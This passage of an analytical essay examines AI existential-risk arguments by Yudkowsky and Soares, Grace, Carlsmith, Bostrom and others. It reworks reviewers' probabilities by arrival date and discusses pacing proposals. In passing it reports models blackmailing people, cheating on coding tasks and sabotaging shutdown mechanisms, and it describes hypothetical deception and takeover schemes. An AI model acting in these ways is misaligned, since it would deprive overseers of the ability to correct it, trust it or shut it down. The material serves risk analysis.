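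They also criticise the theory's record. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that models with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Every day millions of people use AI systems in situations the training data never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

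Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly conversation is weak evidence about what a model wants, because its developers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people trust the coworker partly from long experience of coworkers, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems powerful enough to get away with killing people.

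Yudkowsky and Soares point to evidence from existing models, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, another Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect cases like these if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues respond that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human, so these examples fit a theory of human drives better.

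This makes "unfalsifiable" too strong a word. Barnett and colleagues argue both that the theory makes no testable predictions and that the behaviour of current models counts against it, but evidence can't count against a theory that is compatible with everything. A more defensible version of their complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't commit beforehand to predictions about how weaker models would behave.

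Probability theory also limits how they can use their list. For any possible observation E,

P(theory) = P(E) × P(theory | E) + P(not E) × P(theory | not E).

Today's confidence in the alien-drives theory must equal the average of the confidence one would have after each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if catching a model in blackmail would raise confidence, not catching one must lower it. Suppose a researcher gives the theory a 50% chance and thinks a safety test would catch a new model in blackmail 20% of the time if the theory is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Her confidence rises to 80% if the model fails the test, but falls only to about 46% if it passes. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably treat good behaviour as much weaker evidence than bad behaviour, but they can't ignore it, because it accumulates. After ten passes on independent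 tests, her confidence would be down to about 15%.

If models learn to behave well whenever someone is testing them, a pass would be almost equally likely whether or not the theory is true, and even a hundred passes might be little evidence either way.

### Testing the conditional on weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to discount how today's models behave. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work "on the first try" once it is. On this view, weaker models could behave well for decades before a disaster.

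Barnett and colleagues deny that there will be such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but people can still see the problems and correct them. OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. A December 2025 Lawfare review judged the book's thesis unproven and listed what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open.

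If nothing before the line reveals what happens after it, the optimistic claim "If people build superintelligence, they will be fine" is as hard to test on today's models as the book's title. Barnett and colleagues could still appeal to cars and planes, which became safer through repeated correction, but that assumes people can survive mistakes with superintelligence. The difficulty of testing is therefore a reason for both sides to be less confident, especially those who are most certain.

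Grace's post contains more modest tests, none of which needs a date. After each gap she finds in the argument, she describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. In one, companies that try to make AI without goals of its own do so easily, and training never produces an agent by surprise. In another, AI systems trained to care about what particular people care about usually do, as far as anyone can tell. Researchers can look for both patterns in the models they already have.

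One of Grace's examples has already drawn a reply. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, might lead to a future that consists of a single pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet AI image generators almost never leave out the nose. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

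Jenner and Treutlein replied that an image generator only has to produce more examples of something it has seen many times. An AI that outperforms people has no examples to copy, so developers might train it to score as highly as possible on some measure of success. When researchers search for the image that a face-recognition system rates as most face-like, the result isn't a face. Both examples come from ordinary systems of 2022. The disagreement is about which of them a superhuman AI would resemble, and experiments on more capable models can provide evidence about that long before anyone builds one.

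## Whether the danger depends on when the AI arrives

If researchers keep testing models for decades, they will probably learn something about how to control them. An AI system built in 2060 might then be less dangerous than an equally capable one built in 2030. Grace doesn't distinguish between these cases in her claims, but some of her reasons for the claims describe AI research as it was in 2022.

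### Present tenses in Grace's outline

Grace's first claim is that superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed. The commercial reason should last, since customers in 2060 will presumably still want systems that work out the steps for themselves. The coherence arguments don't depend on the date either, because they concern how inconsistent preferences disadvantage any agent. But Grace limits her point about training with the phrase "at least via the methods that are likely to be used". She wrote that she didn't know what kind of entity machine learning most naturally produces, and guessed that it was closer to a bundle of reflexes than to a determined planner, "at least at present". If developers use a different method in 2060, someone will have to reconsider what kind of entity it produces.

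The second claim, that the systems' goals will probably be bad, rests partly on the point that most goals give a system a reason to seek resources, which doesn't depend on the date. It also rests on the difficulty of giving a powerful system any specific goal. Grace writes, "We don't know of any procedure to do it", which describes only what is known now. Elsewhere in her post, she explicitly limits a similar point, describing the dangers of systems that single-mindedly maximise something "in the absence of great advances in the field of AI alignment".

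One of the reasons for the second claim may be out of date. Yudkowsky's example of a mistake is leaving out boredom, which Grace thinks is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory. Writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky made the argument. By 2022 developers were training AI on examples instead. Training on examples may not be enough to make a superhuman system safe, but it would probably lead to different mistakes.

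Her third claim, that AI systems could take control from humans, depends on what defenses humans have. A system slightly smarter than any person might overpower the institutions of 2030 but not those of 2060, which could have trustworthy AI systems of their own.

Grace could make her second claim less dependent on the date by adding a condition: if people build superhuman AI *before anyone knows how to choose its goals*, those goals will probably be bad. MIRI similarly limits its prediction of extinction to roughly current understanding and methods. But the date still affects whether the condition holds, because the longer people take to build the AI, the more likely somebody is to have found a way to choose its goals.

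### Fifty years of progress in one probability

Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. In explaining that figure, he writes that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect". But researchers get the full fifty years only if APS systems arrive close to 2070. If the systems arrive in 2030, researchers will have had nine years since he wrote. Because he gives a single probability for both cases, the 40% is best read as an average over the arrival dates he considered possible. A reader who shares his reasoning but expects APS systems in 2030 should probably use a higher number.

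His fifth premise, that AI systems' power-seeking will disempower humanity, also depends on the date, but a later date could make it either more or less likely. He expects people to have much better ways of detecting and containing misbehaving AI than they had in 2021, partly because other AI systems will help. But by then much more of the world's infrastructure may also be automated, and an AI system could take over an automated factory or weapon more easily than one that needs people to run it. The sixth premise depends much less on timing, because permanently losing control would be about as bad in 2070 as in 2030.

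Carlsmith also says that later dates would raise his numbers. A catastrophe by 2100 must be at least as likely as one by 2070, because any catastrophe that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The higher numbers don't imply that later systems would be more dangerous, and AI built in 2090 could be much safer than AI built in 2040.

### Why later AI might be safer

The most obvious reason a later arrival might be safer is that researchers would have more time to work on alignment. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a figure between Toby Ord's 10% for this century, which assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible with no alignment work. He then guessed that each year of research would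 lower the risk by about one percentage point, to 42% for a superintelligence that arrives in 2030, 22% for one in 2050 and 2% for one in 2070.

McAleese did not base this straight line on measurements, and he calls the estimates very uncertain. Progress might slow as researchers solve the easier problems. But the number of researchers was growing, and their experiments should become more relevant as existing models come to resemble the eventual superintelligence. He guessed these effects would roughly cancel out.

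People might also learn from weaker systems. Carlsmith expects some of these to lie, break out of test environments or seize resources while still easy to correct. He calls such incidents warning shots and would prefer them to come early. A frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or even an international ban. He points out that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and that people have so far refrained from cloning humans.

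The calendar year matters less than the time between the warnings and the dangerous systems. If AI made little progress until 2088 and then went from harmless to superhuman in two years, people in 2090 could be less prepared than people who had watched AI improve gradually from 2025 to 2045. Political support for safety may also depend more on AI's capabilities than on the date. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If so, decades of waiting before then might do little to improve institutions.

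A long warning does not guarantee a good response. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. Developers may also respond to a warning in the wrong way. If they train a system by punishing the lies they catch, the system may learn to tell only lies they won't catch.

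### Why later AI might be no safer, or more dangerous

Cheaper computing could make later AI more dangerous. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers are already abundant when it becomes possible to build superintelligence. At first, only a few large companies or governments could afford to build it. As prices fell, smaller groups would join them, and some might have no money for a safety team. More competitors would make a race more likely and an agreement harder to reach. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build superintelligence. McAleese adds that war, or just worse relations, between great powers could encourage reckless development.

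These dangers have to be weighed against the benefit of another few decades of alignment research. McAleese's straight line represents only the effect of that research, and he doesn't estimate how much the dangers would add to the risk.

Researchers may also be unable to make much progress on safety until they have the dangerous system in front of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds a version of this idea into a model of when to launch AGI. He assumes that safety research advances at a moderate pace before AGI exists, because researchers don't know how the final system will work. Once they have it, they can run experiments on it and use its abilities to speed up their work. He supposes that progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that.

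On this model, a ten-year pause before AGI exists could achieve less than a much shorter pause between building it and deploying it. If researchers made no progress on safety before AGI existed, and nothing else changed, AI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. Bostrom doesn't claim this. The model also assumes that researchers can study AGI without losing control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety methods must already work the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

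### Forecasts for different arrival dates

Some forecasters have estimated directly how the risk varies with the arrival date. In Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022), each period has a separate question. In November 2025 the figures were:

| When AGI arrives | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

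These figures suggest that the arrival date matters a great deal over the next few decades and hardly at all after about 2040. But they are weak evidence, because the questions are due to resolve in 2125, so most forecasters will never find out how well they did, and because someone with no idea might also enter 50%.

Even accurate forecasts of this kind wouldn't show what a delay would achieve. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2045, it may have been hard to build, or governments may have already restricted it, and either could go with a lower risk. Pushing AGI from 2035 to 2045 therefore wouldn't necessarily lower the risk from 28% to 16%. Similarly, hospital patients who wait longest for an operation may have the best survival rate because surgeons treat the most urgent cases first, but making an urgent patient wait would not give them the same chance of survival.

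### Averaging over arrival dates

If the risk varies with the arrival date, then an undated probability of catastrophe is an average. The open-ended conditional risk, meaning the probability that catastrophe ever follows if the AI arrives at some time, is

open-ended conditional risk = Σ P(arrival in period t | arrival at some time) × P(catastrophe ever follows | arrival in period t).

The symbol Σ means adding up the products for all the periods. The first probabilities are weights that must sum to 100%, so someone who thinks the AI may never arrive first has to divide each of them by the probability that it ever does.

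Suppose two people agree about how dangerous the AI would be in each period but disagree about when it will arrive:

| When the AI arrives | Risk, according to both | First person's weight | Second person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| 2031–2050 | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| After 2050 | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| **Open-ended conditional risk** | | **25%** | **10.5%** |

The first person's answer is 0.70 × 30% + 0.25 × 15% + 0.05 × 5% = 25%. The second person's is 0.10 × 30% + 0.30 × 15% + 0.60 × 5% = 10.5%. If they compared only these totals, each might think the other was wrong about how hard AI is to control, even though they agree about that. If they both thought the risk was 20% in every period, they would both answer 20% despite their different weights.

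The same thing can happen with a claim that contains no numbers. Suppose two readers of Grace's post both think that superhuman AI has a 70% chance of leading to a bad future if it arrives before 2040 and a 30% chance if it arrives later. If one expects it in 2032 and the other in 2080, the first will agree that the future will probably be bad if people build superhuman AI and the second will disagree, even though the claim doesn't mention a date.

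News about timing can therefore change someone's undated estimate without any news about safety. In 2021, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in 2049. By July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030. Someone who was sure of each date at the time, and who used the figures in the earlier table, would have raised their undated risk estimate from 16% to 28%. Real forecasters are less sure of the date, so their estimates would probably move by a different amount.

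### Slowing down on purpose

If AI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, a delay would postpone the danger without reducing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a slowdown would reduce the danger. He wanted developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". On his view, extra time helps because careful work takes time.

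Anthropic had already delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced Amodei's explanation. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

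The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, while Anthropic's other research continues (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

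Gould and Bostock (2026) looked instead at artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

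All these estimates measure how much later the AI would arrive, not how much safer it would be. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security flaw, that could help much more than three extra days of ordinary research. But if safety improved only at McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, three days would lower the risk by less than a hundredth of a point, and 126 days by about a third of a point.

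Amodei evidently expects much faster progress than that. Gould and Bostock quote his claim that with "even an extra year or two", "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposed in July delaying superintelligence until 2040. Amodei and Lifland agree that later AI could be safer, but disagree about how quickly the risk would fall, which neither has measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

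The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed this to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He thinks the driver should stop. A slower car still reaches the edge unless the driver can use the extra time to find out where the edge is, so the comparison assumes that safety research won't progress fast enough.

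### How long to wait

Even if waiting makes AI safer, it may not be worth waiting long. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, he supposes, they have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching whenever

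(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays come at rates in between. However, if the initial risk is extreme and safety hardly improves at all, the best choice is never to launch. In many versions of the model, the best policy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

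This advice depends heavily on whose interests count. McAleese guesses that the risk is 50% and falls by one point a year. On that guess, waiting a year would raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 51%. But a person with a life expectancy of 40 years has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so their chance of living through a successful launch would fall to 0.975 × 51%, or about 49.7%. On Bostrom's approach, they should prefer to launch now, while someone who wants only to prevent human extinction should prefer to wait.

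The second person would also have to consider other threats to humanity. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the existential risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.003% a year, far less than the one percentage point he thinks a year of alignment research would gain. The risk from other future technologies, such as engineered pandemics, is much higher, at about 8% over the century, but that still averages less than a tenth of a point a year. If alignment research slowed down or these technologies became more dangerous, however, further delay could increase the total risk.

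Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says his analysis doesn't by itself justify any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström still counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make AI more dangerous. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military projects. Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. AGI that arrived in 2040 after a poorly enforced ban could therefore be more dangerous than AGI that arrived in the same year after a well-run slowdown.

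In one version of Bostrom's model, developers decide when to launch by testing the system repeatedly as they make it safer, rather than choosing a date in advance. They launch sooner if it passes and keep working on it if it fails. He assumes the tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one.

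## Turning a dated estimate into an undated one

Two people can put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 2% and still disagree about how dangerous the AI would be. One may expect dangerous systems soon and trust people to control them. The other may think such systems would be very hard to control but doubt that anyone will be able to build them by then. Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed in roughly this way. When comparing such estimates, it helps to separate each person's view of when dangerous systems will be built from their view of what would happen afterward.

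### Dividing by the chance of arrival

If a catastrophe requires a certain kind of AI, it can't happen by year T unless the AI has also arrived by year T. So

P(catastrophe by T) = P(arrival by T) × P(catastrophe by T | arrival by T).

The last term is the windowed conditional risk. Dividing a person's dated estimate by their credence in arrival gives this figure.

Dividing Carlsmith's 5.1% by 0.65 gives an undated estimate of 7.9%. Multiplying his last five credences gives the same answer. He notes that his numbers are specifically for 2070, and that "conditioning on the development of sufficiently advanced systems" would raise them.

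The division also shows where a forecaster's optimism comes from. A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, pointed out that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was a lot of confidence. Of those 95 points, 35 are the chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by then, and the other 60 are the chance that people will be able to build them but will avoid catastrophe.

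In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. By the same arithmetic, if he had only become certain that APS systems would arrive, his estimate would have risen to 7.9%, or to about 10% with the extra point or two he allows for cases outside the premises. He had therefore probably also raised his credence in at least one later premise, possibly because an earlier arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe before 2070.

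Dividing the probability of catastrophe by the probability that the AI arrives gives the wrong answer if some of the catastrophes don't require that AI. Carlsmith mentions that systems that don't meet the APS definition might also seek power. Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave a 30% chance of the catastrophe it describes and a 35–40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI. It makes sense to divide the 30% by his 65% for the arrival of APS systems, but not the 35–40%, because that figure may include disasters that could happen without them.

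### Comparing the reviewers

Twelve people published reviews of the report, and most gave a probability for each premise. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), did part of the conversion himself in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He gave APS systems a 25% chance of arriving by 2070 and put the overall risk at about 0.5%. He calculated that his overall estimate would be about 1.3% with Carlsmith's 65% for arrival. It would be 2.1% if arrival were certain. His overall estimate is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, with a factor of 2.6 due to their disagreement about arrival and a factor of 3.8 due to the later premises.

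Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, answered the same questions in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He gave 30% for arrival and 0.4% overall, so his estimate conditional on arrival is 1.4%. He considered his most important disagreement to be with the third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and gave it only 15%. He observed that planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. He thought it was still an open question whether useful AI systems would be more like planes or trousers.

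The table does the same for all the reviewers whose answers allow it. The last column multiplies each person's probabilities for the later premises.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070, in their own estimate | Arrival by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070, given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 77% | 85% | 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 65% | 77% | 57% |
| Eli Lifland, AI forecaster | 30% | 65% | 46% |
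| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 12% | 75% | 15% |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 9% | 65% | 14% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 5% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% | 55% | 6.4% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 25% | 2.1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 30% | 1.4% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% | 75% | 0.00003% |

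Only Wallace's ranking changes much. His overall estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his conditional estimate is more than twice Carlsmith's and also exceeds Levinstein's and Nanda's. The anonymous engineer gave the same overall estimate as Wallace, 2%, but thought APS systems would almost certainly arrive, so the engineer's conditional estimate is about a seventh of Wallace's. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel stay near the bottom. They expected APS systems later than Carlsmith did, but they would still be more optimistic than him if they agreed with him about arrival.

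Most of Wallace's optimism concerned whether APS systems would arrive and, if they did, whether safe ones would be much harder to build. He put the chance that they would be much harder at only 30%. If they were, he gave a 71% chance that the dangerous ones would do a trillion dollars of damage and then disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave the same two steps a 26% chance.

Wallace gave no probability for the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so the 17% is calculated as if it were certain. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise would lower the estimate to 16%, still above Levinstein's and Nanda's figures, and Aschenbrenner's 50% would lower it to 8.6%, only just above Carlsmith's. Rounding also matters more when the chance of arrival is small. Wallace's premises multiply to 1.7%, which gives 17% when divided by the 10% chance of arrival, but his rounded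 2% would give 20%.

Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* lists Wallace among the philosophers who signed a 2023 statement calling for the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His signature is further evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't confirm the calculation, because someone could reasonably sign with a conditional figure of either 17% or 2%.

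Some overall estimates differ from the product of the premises. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%. He worried that dividing an argument into many stages makes the total too low, and he gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself. Dividing 65% by his 77% for arrival gives 84%, much higher than the 57% in the table, though he ranks second with either figure. The 84% is probably closer to what he believed, since he distrusted the multiplication.

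Soares didn't use the six premises as written. He gave 85% for arrival, 95% for a premise like the third, and 95% for catastrophe if both were true. The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, left the third premise blank and may have misread the last one, so a conditional figure based on their answers would mean little.

### Catastrophes after the deadline

The figures in the last column still leave out catastrophes after 2070, so the chance that catastrophe *ever* follows could be higher.

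Suppose arrivals are spread evenly between 2030 and 2070, and any catastrophe comes exactly 20 years after arrival. Only arrivals by 2050 can cause a catastrophe by the 2070 deadline, so half of the catastrophes come too late to count. If 16% of arrivals eventually lead to catastrophe, the dated estimate is only 8%.

More generally,

P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(arrival in year t) × P(catastrophe within T − t years | arrival in year t),

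with the sum taken over every year until T. An arrival in the last year before the deadline contributes almost nothing unless catastrophe follows almost at once. A reviewer who gives one probability for arrival and one for the total hasn't said how the arrivals are spread or how long the catastrophe would take, so nobody can work out the missing part by division alone.

With arrivals spread evenly over the same forty years, Carlsmith's 7.9% could correspond to any of these:

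| Time from arrival to catastrophe | Share of catastrophes before the deadline | Chance that catastrophe ever follows an arrival by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 years | 75% | 10.5% |
| 20 years | 50% | 15.8% |
| 30 years | 25% | 31.6% |

Carlsmith's replies to Garfinkel suggest that he had a fairly short delay in mind. He gave most weight to two scenarios. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a relatively short period, such as less than five years. But the takeover might not start as soon as it becomes possible to build APS systems. Companies would first have to build and deploy them, and people might keep the early ones under control for some time.

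In the scenario that worried Aschenbrenner most, the delay is much longer. AI systems behave well while people gradually give them more control, including control of armies, and then turn on people ten years later. He also mentioned a "crazy 20 year deception scheme". He found such stories implausible, partly because rival countries would be unlikely to put similar systems in charge of their armies. Even so, a 20-year scheme that began in 2055 would cause an existential catastrophe in 2075, which his estimate for 2070 should leave out.

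It isn't clear how much the reviewers allowed for the deadline. Strictly speaking, they should have lowered their answers for the later premises to exclude catastrophes that would come too late. But when Carlsmith explains why his fourth and fifth premises might be false, he mentions warnings, limits on the systems' abilities and people's efforts to correct them, and doesn't mention running out of time. His 7.9% may therefore already be close to his answer without a deadline, so using the table to raise it could be a mistake.

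The open-ended conditional risk also covers systems that arrive after 2070, which may be safer. Suppose there is a 65% chance that APS systems arrive by 2070, a 25% chance that they arrive later and a 10% chance that they never arrive. If the risk is 9% for the early arrivals and half that for the later ones, the average is (0.65 × 9% + 0.25 × 4.5%) ÷ 0.90, or about 7.8%. In this example, including late catastrophes raises the figure, and including late arrivals brings it back to about its original value.

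This also limits what Carlsmith's remark about later dates implies, because a later deadline can lower the windowed conditional risk even though it can't lower the total risk. If he had given APS systems an 85% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the chance of catastrophe by then at 6%, the conditional risk would have been 7.1%, lower than his 7.9% for 2070.

### Constant yearly rates

Another way to compare estimates with different dates is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the probability over N years is *p*, the yearly probability is

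*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/N).

A 10% risk over a century becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105% a year. Dividing 10% by 100 gives 0.1%, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened already. One can calculate the risk for any other period from the yearly rate. Over 44 years, it is 4.5%.

This works well for asteroids. They already exist, and the number of large ones that might hit the Earth hardly changes within a human lifetime, so the risk in 2090 is about the same as in 2030.

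At a constant rate, Carlsmith's 5.1% over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 works out to about 0.11% a year, which nearly matches an estimate of 10% over the next hundred years. But a constant rate also implies about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe between 2021 and 2026, which nothing in his report supports. The catastrophe he describes can't begin until people are able to build APS systems, so most of the risk belongs in the years after that.

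Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2035 and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of the next ten years, after which people know how to control it. The total risk is about 9.6%. Spreading this evenly over a century gives roughly 0.1% a year, which is too high before 2035 and after 2045. Between those dates it is a tenth of the true figure, which would mislead anyone using it to plan safety work for 2040.

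If forecasters want a yearly rate of existential risk from AI, it makes more sense to count from when the relevant systems arrive. They would still need a separate forecast of the arrival date, and the rate might fall as people learn to control the systems or rise as more people get access to them.

### The first premise in December 2026

The conditional figures matter more as arrival becomes more likely. Carlsmith drew on several forecasts for his 65%, including a model by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that gave transformative AI more than a 65% chance by 2070. He also cited a 2017 survey in which the typical expert's answer for 2066 varied from 3% to more than 50%, depending on how the researchers worded the question. He thought a probability below 10% would be "weirdly confident", and Wallace's estimate was exactly 10%.

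An APS system needs agentic planning, strategic awareness and advanced capability.

*Agentic planning* was the easiest of the three conditions to meet in 2021. Carlsmith counted AlphaGo and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars as agentic planners. He was unsure about GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, because its writing didn't show whether it was planning. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that take an objective from a customer, choose a series of steps and carry them out. A system may qualify even if it has no goals until someone gives it a task, so it would be hard to argue that none of them meets the condition.

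Modern language models can sensibly discuss what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to prevent a shutdown, but to have *strategic awareness*, an APS system must also use this knowledge in its own plans.

Some tests suggest that models can do this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes experiments in which Palisade Research gave basic maths problems to models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to see how they would respond to being shut down. Some OpenAI models avoided shutdown by default, and sometimes tried to sabotage the shutdown mechanism even when told to allow it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts are similar evidence. A model might avoid shutdown only because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, without any wider plan to keep power, but it would still have to recognise that shutdown would stop it from finishing. The best models have probably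 been able to recognise this since at least 2025.

*Advanced capability* is the hardest to judge. A system must outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power and be able to automate those tasks almost fully. Clark reports a study that found language models more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list, but the paid participants aren't the world's best persuaders, and winning people over in an experiment doesn't show that a model could run a political campaign without human help.

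AI research is a better test, because a system that could do all of it might also improve itself. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research, but Lifland's later estimates still put full automation in the future. On this evidence, the best systems of 2026 could do much of the research but had not automated all of it. METR was reassured by the models' limited abilities, but those limits don't prove that the models weren't APS systems, since an APS system can be too weak to be very dangerous.

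Two details of the definition make it easier to meet. First, Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he measures "advanced" against the world as it was when he wrote, so a system that could have gained great power in 2021 would qualify even if better defences now held it back. Second, a system could qualify by excelling at engineering and military strategy, even if it was poor at most other work.

It isn't certain that anyone could build an APS system in December 2026, mainly because of the requirement for nearly full automation. But the premise only requires this to become possible and affordable by 2070, which is more than forty years away. The median Metaculus forecast already puts general AI, a higher standard, in 2030. A credence of 65% now looks much too low, and about 95% or higher seems more reasonable. The premise would most plausibly fail because of a lasting ban on such systems that stops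 the research itself, or a disaster that halts it.

### What the 2021 numbers become

If arrival is certain, each person's dated estimate rises to the conditional figure in the reviewers' table. Carlsmith's rises from 5.1% to 7.9% and Wallace's from about 2% to 17%. If the chance of arrival is 95%, Carlsmith's estimate is 7.5%, so the remaining doubt about the definition makes little difference.

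The second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, is also harder to doubt than it was. One of Carlsmith's reasons for caution was that the AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked either agentic planning or strategic awareness, which might have been a clue about the kinds of system the economy would need. That clue now points the other way, because companies are competing to sell agents. Treating this premise as certain too changes the order again:

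| Reviewer | If the first premise is true | If the first two premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 14% | 28% |
| Levinstein | 15% | 23% |
| Wallace | 17% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Nanda gave the second premise only 50%, while Wallace gave it 80%. If both premises are treated as certain, Nanda's figure is the highest of the five. Wallace's figure in the first column was higher than Nanda's and Levinstein's because they had more doubts about incentives. He was no more pessimistic than they were about what would happen after that.

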